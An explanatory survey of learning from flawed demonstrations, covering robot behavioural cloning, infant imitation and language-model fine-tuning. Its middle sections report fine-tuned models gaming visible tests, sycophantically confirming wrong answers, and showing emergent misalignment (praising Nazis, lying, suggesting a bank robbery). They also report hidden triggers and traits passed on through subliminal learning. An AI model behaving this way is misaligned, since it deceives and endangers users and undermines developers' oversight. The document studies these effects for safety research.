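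De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that fits this pattern. A policy given the car's past positions predicted unseen recordings better than a policy without them. But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, and needed human intervention more than twice as often. In their own tests, they added the previous action to the inputs in five simple control tasks and games. In the Atari games, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did.

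All of this can happen even when the demonstration is flawless. The policy copies useful actions at the wrong times, unlike an overimitating child, who copies a useless action. Its problem is closer to that of the chimpanzee that could not see which actions released the food from the opaque box.

### Finding the real cause

An experimenter could test whether the light makes the driver brake by switching it on and off independently of the pedal. In the recordings above, the driver is braking in 98% of the frames in which the light is on. If the experimenter switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking only about 8% of the time, as she does overall. Researchers write the first probability as *p*(brake | light on) and the second as *p*(brake | do(light on)). They differ because the light predicts braking but doesn't cause it.

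With many possible causes, testing every combination is impractical. De Haan and colleagues compressed each image from the game Pong into 30 numbers, and any of the more than a billion subsets of those numbers might matter. They trained one network on random subsets, hiding the other numbers each time. To find the best subset, they either let the policy act with different subsets and compared its scores, or asked the expert what to do in situations where versions of the policy disagreed.

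Comparing scores identified the true causes in two control tasks within tens of runs, and undid most of the damage in the Atari games. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The first method needs a score and the second needs an available expert, and the recordings provide neither. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid needing either by varying a task's starting situation, but they tested this only on two simple simulated systems.

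In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) blame the failure on limited data or a limited network, rather than causal confusion, and argue that it gets worse because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. The recordings contain frames in which the light is off and the driver starts to brake, so plain cloning should learn the right rule if it has enough of these frames and a network able to represent the driver's behaviour. The researchers accept that more data would not help if the driver were responding to something missing from the recording, such as a siren in a video without sound.

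The disagreement mainly affects which remedy to choose. If Spencer and colleagues are right, many failures can be fixed with just more varied recordings, or with a simulator that shows which situations the policy gets into. But rare frames contribute little to the loss, so a policy might need a great many recordings before it stopped relying on the light.

### Repeating the last action

Many other inputs reveal what the demonstrator just did. For example, two successive images show whether a car is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one in which the driver sets off, but it would never leave the light if it were controlling the car.

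Wen and colleagues expected this "copycat problem" to occur when a demonstrator's actions change slowly and a policy can infer them from recent observations. They trained policies to imitate experts controlling six simulated bodies, then measured how well past actions predicted the next one. For all six bodies, the imitating policies were more predictable by this measure than the experts. Some of the policies trained to control a simulated running animal never started moving.

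A similar fault affects driving, where a policy that has stopped tends to stay stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found this in realistic simulated traffic and called it the "inertia problem". *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) attributes it to the recordings, in which slow cars are usually not accelerating.

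Developers can hide the past from a policy, but some tasks require memory. Newer designs also have different faults. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, and found that these policies' actions depended too little on their earlier ones. Training the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones roughly tripled their average success rate when they used long histories.

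That remedy doesn't always work. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password on buttons that moved between runs, so it had to remember how many it had pressed. It succeeded 55.5% of the time. The researchers then trained its network to predict the number of buttons pressed so far. The predictions improved on the expert's recordings, but their accuracy during the robot's own runs fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell to 19.0%. The recordings covered few of the histories that a less skilful robot could produce, so the network had probably learned cues that worked only for the expert. Giving the network only key moments, such as each button press, worked better. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate with this method was 70% higher than with the best alternative.

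### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrator also encountered. Over a task of *T* steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *T*ε. The first mistake may take the policy somewhere no demonstration covered, such as the edge of the road. In the worst case it then does everything wrong, which adds up to at most *T* mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most:

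*T*ε × *T* = ε*T*²

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 10. Calculating this worst case exactly gives about 5, because the first mistake, if there is one, comes about halfway through on average. But the exact figure also grows roughly with the square of *T* as long as mistakes are rare.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy drives, and the expert indicates what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these corrections to the recordings, trains the policy again and repeats the process. The policy thus learns how to act after its own mistakes. If its error rate in those situations is also ε, the expected number of mistakes is:

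*T* × ε = 0.1

This is one mistake every ten runs, instead of up to ten per run. The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve at the edge of the road than in the middle of a lane.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. The general bound is *uT*ε, where *u* is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *u* is small if the expert can quickly steer back, but it can be as large as *T* if the car has gone over a cliff, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original bound. Spencer and colleagues add that people find it difficult to give the right steering commands for a car they are not controlling.

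### When the bound is too pessimistic

A given error rate may cause as much loss as the classical bound allows, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can need far fewer demonstrations than the bound suggested. In the older analysis, *n* demonstrations reduce the error rate ε to about *C*/*n*, where *C* measures how many different policies the network could represent. The expected loss on a task of length *T* is then about *CT*²/*n*, so a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same expected loss.

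Foster and colleagues instead considered the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. They proved that with the logarithmic loss given above, which developers already use, this chance is only about *C*/*n*. A departure leads to at most *T* mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about *CT*/*n*, and a task twice as long needs only twice as many demonstrations. With *C* = 10, *n* = 1,000 and *T* = 100, and leaving out constant factors, the new bound is 1 mistake in 100 steps, while the older bound is 100, which guarantees nothing.

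The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. In practice, networks nearly always use the same parameters at every step, but human demonstrators don't always do the same thing in the same situation. When the expert varies in this way, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) adds that errors can also build up when the network cannot represent the expert.

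Another difficulty is that a policy can't match an expert's steering angle exactly, the way it can match a chess move. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions like steering, the errors of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances normally die away. Diffusion policies can avoid the problem, as can policies that commit to several actions at a time or learn from demonstrations covering a wide range of situations.

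These are worst cases. When Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, its performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer. How fast errors accumulate evidently depends heavily on the task and the policy.

Human correction remains useful in practice. In Guo, Dong and colleagues' *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), an operator takes over when a robot is about to fail, and a small network learns to correct the large model that normally controls the robot. Developers would naturally include the large model's proposed action in the small network's input, which allows a shortcut. If the model proposes a movement of 5 millimetres and the operator makes one of 7, the right correction is 2, and a network given the 5 can produce it by predicting the 7 and subtracting. The network then has to learn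 the operator's whole action from a few examples, and makes no use of what the large model has learned.

Guo and colleagues class this as another form of causal confusion, and they addressed it by hiding the proposed action. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. They describe causal confusion as a continuing risk because each new form has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert.

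### What poor demonstrations do to a robot

Many demonstrators are not experts. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used demonstrations from six people of varying skill, who remotely controlled a simulated robot arm to move a can into a bin or fit a square nut onto a rod. The less skilled operators took longer. The researchers trained two policies to imitate each skill group's demonstrations, one that saw only the present and another with a memory of earlier steps.

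| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the best operators | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 from average operators | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from the worst operators | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from the best and 100 from the worst | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

*Success rates of the trained policies, from Mandlekar and colleagues.*

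Poor demonstrations harmed the policies most on the nut task, which requires more precision. Adding them to good demonstrations made the policy without memory worse but improved the one with memory. Perhaps memory let the policy infer from its recent movements which kind of operator it was imitating, as a language model can infer an author's traits from earlier text.

Memory helped here, although it has harmed many driving policies. But when policies that were given the exact positions of objects also received the speed of the robot's hand or details of its joints, their success rates fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. Success rates fell much less for policies that used camera images.

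Failed demonstrations are a different problem, because cloning gives them the same weight as successful ones. One operator recorded a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions, deliberately throwing the can out of the bin in the failures. The policy without memory trained on these demonstrations succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on 200 successful demonstrations by an experienced operator.

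### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Even successful demonstrations can make a policy worse, so developers need a way to find the harmful ones. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how a policy's success rate would change if training gave slightly more weight to a particular demonstration. They first run the trained policy several times and score each run 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then calculate how strongly each recorded action encouraged each action that the policy took:

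influence of a demonstration = average over runs of (score / *H*) × Σ (influence of each recorded action on each action taken)

Here *H* is the number of steps in a run. A demonstration gets a high value if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and a low value if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. On the simulated tasks from Mandlekar and colleagues' study, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen by this value, could match the best existing results. Choosing demonstrations by general measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random. The main drawback, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is that calculating the values takes about as much computing as training the policy.

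*Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead keeps the demonstrations that most help a policy predict a small set of trusted ones. It scores each recorded action by its largest influence on any single trusted example, because averaging the influence over the whole trusted set gave noisy results and tended to select near-duplicates. The method needs no trial runs, but a policy that predicts better does not necessarily perform better. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version of a policy that best predicted unseen recordings, its success rate was at least 10% lower than the best version's, and in some cases it failed every time.

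## What a pretrained model learns from flawed training answers

A robot policy often learns its task from the demonstrations alone, but a language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, often including the right answer to a question that the demonstrator gets wrong. The model may still copy the flawed answers. It may also start to behave badly in areas the training data didn't cover, or it may become more accurate than the answers it learned from.

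### Copying false answers

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, measured copying by varying the share of false answers in the fine-tuning data. Cho collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For most of them, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and another for a randomly chosen wrong one. Cho then fine-tuned two early 13-billion-parameter models and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

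| False answers in the training data | LLaMA 1 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| All | 26.5% | 19.7% |

*Accuracy on MMLU, from Cho.*

Both models tolerated many false answers, partly because the errors were random. If half the answers to a four-option question are false, the right option still appears 50% of the time and each wrong one only about 17%. All four options become equally common when 75% of the answers are false. LLaMA 2 still scored 49% at that point, so it was probably relying on what it had learned in pretraining.

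When every training answer was false, LLaMA 2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing. To score that low, it must have had some information about which answers were right. Its answers to Cho also included the claim that humans live on the Sun, with a reason. This behavior is closer to overimitation than most copying by language models, but the model had learned a general rule of answering wrongly, which differs from copying a useless step. Retraining on correct answers restored most, but not all, of the lost performance.

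Newer experiments use more realistic flaws. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs, and it learned to write such programs. They also trained a small model on maths problems in which the user proposed a correct solution and the assistant praised it. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. As with the brake light, the data didn't separate the real reason for the praise, that the solution was correct, from something that always accompanied it, that the user had proposed it.

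### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

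Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code apparently didn't either when the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. The security holes alone therefore can't explain the result. The reason for the request also mattered, much as an adult's framing of a demonstration affects what children learn from it.

Flawed answers outside coding have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets of advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice.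 When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

### Does the model infer a kind of author?

The leading explanation is that training answers are evidence about the assistant's character, much as errors in a text suggest that one of the more careless authors in the pretraining data wrote it. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests that the assistant is malicious or reckless, and a character like that would behave badly elsewhere too.

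A calculation shows why the user's request matters. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 2% of the time. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to 31%, and a second raises it to 95%. But if the user asked for insecure code, and a well-meaning assistant would supply it 95% of the time, the probability stays at about 1%. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually over thousands of examples, so these numbers illustrate which way the probability moves, not how fast.

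Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and checked which features became more active after the model was trained on bad answers. They called the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was active mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several other features were active on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

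The toxic persona feature helps cause misalignment. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the researchers' tests detected any misalignment.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, it had almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. This makes sense if fine-tuning had mostly changed which character the model was playing, because it would then not have to relearn good behaviour in each area separately.

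Nadaf tested whether a model already represents the difference between reckless and careful speakers before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the activity had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

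These results support the idea that fine-tuning uses a representation of character that the model already has. However, blocking that representation also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so Nadaf may have blocked much of the learning as well as its spread. The comparison between insecure and educational code also failed to replicate in this model. Misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the order the author explanation predicts.

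### Objections to the persona explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models' evil behavior did not appear everywhere, though it should if fine-tuning had given them an evil character. They measured how similarly a model represented 822 test prompts and its training prompts before fine-tuning. The less similar a test prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's response tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were simply instructed to act evil showed no such pattern.

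The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Different training data changed the models' internal activity in different ways. In one model, removing the pattern of activity associated with insecure code worsened misalignment from bad medical advice.

This is good evidence against a single evil persona taking over the whole model, but weaker evidence against author inference in general. A model could learn that the assistant is malicious when giving advice without learning much about how it writes code, just as a reader might distrust a newspaper's medical column but not its football results.

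*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. Perhaps the model learns much more about the assistant from a villainous answer written as the assistant's than from a story about a villain.

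*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this as a full explanation. When they repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

### Inoculation prompting

If an unexplained flaw leads the model to a bad conclusion about the assistant, developers can try explaining the flaw. In inoculation prompting, they explicitly request the flaw in the training prompts, fine-tune the model on the unchanged answers, and leave the request out when they use the model.

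Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. Misalignment nearly disappeared, although the model still learned the narrow behaviours. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Another of the datasets contained only answers expressing odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are neither false nor harmful,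 so the model must infer something further from them to become misaligned.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the flawed answer less surprising. If it raises that answer's probability, *q*, from 1% to 90%, the training loss, −ln *q*, falls from 4.6 to 0.1, which leaves much less loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general behaviour. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that in four of five cases, instructions that elicited more of the flaw before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts elicited the flaw.

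Inoculation can also preserve what is useful in a flawed demonstration. Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on programs that cheated on the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code. But the method depends on the prompt's exact wording. In the experiment on excessive agreement, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

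The flaw may also persist but appear only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on educational insecure code, which had seemed safe in the original study. One, GPT-4.1, became misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. After inoculation, prompts resembling the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers are the prompts the model represents most similarly to the training instruction.

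Diluting bad data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its responses to standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. They trained another model on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

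These methods still reduce the harm, but a developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could easily miss what remains.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In an experiment reported in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as the owl, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

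Part of the explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. The student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, so learning to predict those numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other tendencies, including the preference.

The effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each of the model's original weight matrices *W*₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

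*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here training adjusts only the matrices *B* and *A*, and α scales the correction. The rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a rank of 1 means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* by choosing the best learning rate for each rank, and found that transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. Training all the parameters can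 also transfer a preference, but it needs far more data.

The prompt also affects whether a student model shows what it learned. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. Without a prompt, it did so in 13.0%, not much above the 8.9% before training.

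Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models that differed in their initial parameters, training text, size or design, although Cloud and colleagues had thought that teacher and student had to start from the same model. This transfer was usually much weaker than transfer between models with the same starting point. In one family of small models, 97% of students that started from the teacher's own model ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the initial parameters and the order of the training text both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different developers.

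Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a risk when models learn from the output of closely related models, and much less of one when they learn from people. Filtering the data for visible flaws gives little protection. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that unrelated data can also transmit learned abilities and hidden triggers, although the student models performed worse than their teachers. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompting can help against subliminal learning too.

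### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the opposite outcome, in which a student does better than its teacher. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had small models supervise large ones. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, including some that it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure was:

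performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that copy. A student that perfectly imitated its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap, but only about 25% with the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing when it was very small. Results were worst for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10%.

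This seems to conflict with the argument that a better predictor copies errors more faithfully. Burns and colleagues agree that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly, but with limited data it first learns whatever is easiest. A large model already represents many of the tasks well, while a small supervisor's scattered mistakes may follow no pattern that the large model can easily learn. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Cho's false answers were much easier to copy because a model trained only on them could follow one simple rule.

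Students did begin to copy the mistakes as training continued. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The added term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It could also make a student more confident in its own errors.

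Later work has clarified when students improve on their supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives how much a student can gain in a simple type of network. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to a quarter. In other cases, the student does not improve on the supervisor.

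Several theories attribute the improvement to regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data. In subliminal learning, Feng and colleagues found that regularisation strengthened the transfer of a hidden preference. Both can be true if regularisation favours simple patterns. It would then make a student less likely to learn scattered mistakes, but not less likely to learn a simple preference that affects all of the data.

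Students trained by weak supervisors still perform substantially worse than models trained on correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to close this gap by learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust. It warns that confident wrong labels are especially damaging when the student later encounters examples unlike those it was trained on.

Human supervisors may pose a harder problem than small models. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models may never have learned to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. Pretraining teaches models many common human misconceptions. If a human supervisor's labels contain the same misconceptions, a student model may learn them as easily as the truth.

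## Inferring what a fallible demonstrator was trying to do

A learner can work out what a demonstrator was trying to achieve and pursue that goal in its own way, instead of copying her. Someone who watches a neighbour swing at a nail and miss three times learns that the aim is to hit it. But the learner can't observe goals directly, so it has to infer them from the same behaviour that contains the mistakes.

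### Failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether toddlers can infer what an adult was trying to do when he failed. Forty 18-month-olds received five unfamiliar objects, including a toy dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull. Ten first watched an adult succeed with each object, and another ten watched him try three times and fail. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or he dropped a string of beads just outside a cup. He did not comment on his failures or look disappointed.

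Toddlers who saw only failed attempts completed the intended action in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who saw it succeed. The rates were 24% and 20% in two comparison groups, which saw either no demonstration or an adult handling the objects in other ways.

The toddlers did copy some movements. Nine of the ten who watched the adult handle the objects in other ways copied at least one of his arbitrary actions, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Toddlers may pursue the purpose of an action if they can see one, and otherwise copy the movement itself.

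Meltzoff also built a device whose pincers pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off much as the adult's hands had. Of the 30 toddlers who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the 30 who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects.

Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, proposed a simpler explanation, that seeing where the beads can go may be enough to suggest putting them there. Some 19-month-olds saw the objects only before and after the action, while a screen hid the adult's movements. These toddlers completed the action in 48% of trials, compared with 54% for those who watched failed attempts and 25% for those who watched the adult handle the objects in unrelated ways. Toddlers who had watched failed attempts also performed the intended action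 first in only 32% of trials, compared with 60% after a successful demonstration. If they had understood the goal, they might have gone straight to it more often.

This experiment had ten toddlers in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Its explanation also fits poorly with Meltzoff's device, which showed toddlers nearly the same movements without the same effect. But a strange machine differs from a person in many ways, so toddlers may have had other reasons not to follow it.

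### Touching a lamp with the forehead

In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants consider why an adult uses an odd method. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of 14-month-olds later used their heads too, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself. The researchers suggested that infants assume an adult with free hands must have some reason to use her head, whereas one holding a blanket uses it because her hands are occupied.

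Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, found similar results: 71% of infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 29% when she was holding a blanket around herself. But they argued that the blanket had distracted the infants. In another condition, the adult wore it throughout a five-minute warm-up to let infants get used to it. Her hands were still occupied when she touched the light with her head, yet 73% copied her. If infants had been reasoning about why she could not use her hands, the extra time should not have made them copy more. Beisert and colleagues also tried to distract infants from an adult with free hands by putting red smiley faces on the table. Copying fell to 53%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

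A third explanation is that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, as the adult did when her hands were free. Beisert and colleagues point out that this explanation cannot account for why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) also dispute the evidence for it in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*.

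The original result does not always replicate. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found that 46% copied the head touch whether or not the blanket covered the adult's hands. But the adult in this study did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket.

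Two of the original researchers have since revised their explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely admit that the first version was unfalsifiable because it counted both copying and not copying as rational. In their new experiment, infants copied less when the adult was holding the blanket, but only if the adult had communicated with them. They argue that when the adult communicates, infants treat the demonstration as a lesson in how to use the lamp, so using the head becomes part of the goal. Distraction does not easily explain this result, since the blanket was the same whether or not the adult communicated.

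The infants' movements also suggest that they were pursuing a goal. Of the 28 who copied, only three touched the lamp with their foreheads. Others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, or just brought their heads close to it.

Measurements of brain activity provide some further support. *12- to 14-month-olds expect unconstrained agents to act efficiently* (2020) reports that infants showed signs of surprise when a person used her head with her hands free, but not when she did so with her hands restrained. Infants of this age can probably tell when a method is inefficient, but it is less clear that this determines what they copy.

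### Working backwards from actions to rewards

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recorded behaviour and estimates the reward function the demonstrator was pursuing. A system can then pursue the same reward in situations the recordings did not cover, where behavioural cloning would have no examples to copy.

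People make similar inferences when they choose whom to imitate. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had adults collect coloured gems in a computer game. The value of each colour varied between players, and participants first watched two simulated players choose gems. When the game later hid the gems, 63 of 72 participants followed the player who valued the same colours as they did. Most still followed that player when all the gems were new and of unknown value.

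The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Since people don't, researchers more often use a noisy choice model:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

Here *P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the demonstrator chooses action *a* in situation *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts well afterwards. The sum covers every action *a*′ available to her. The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best action.

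With two actions, only the difference between their values matters. If that difference is 1, the demonstrator chooses the better action 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

### Random slips and systematic biases

Suppose a cook adds salt to nine pots of soup and, by mistake, sugar to a tenth. A learner trained by behavioural cloning would put sugar in one in ten soups. A learner that assumed the cook never made mistakes would have to conclude that he liked salt and sugar equally to explain his choices.

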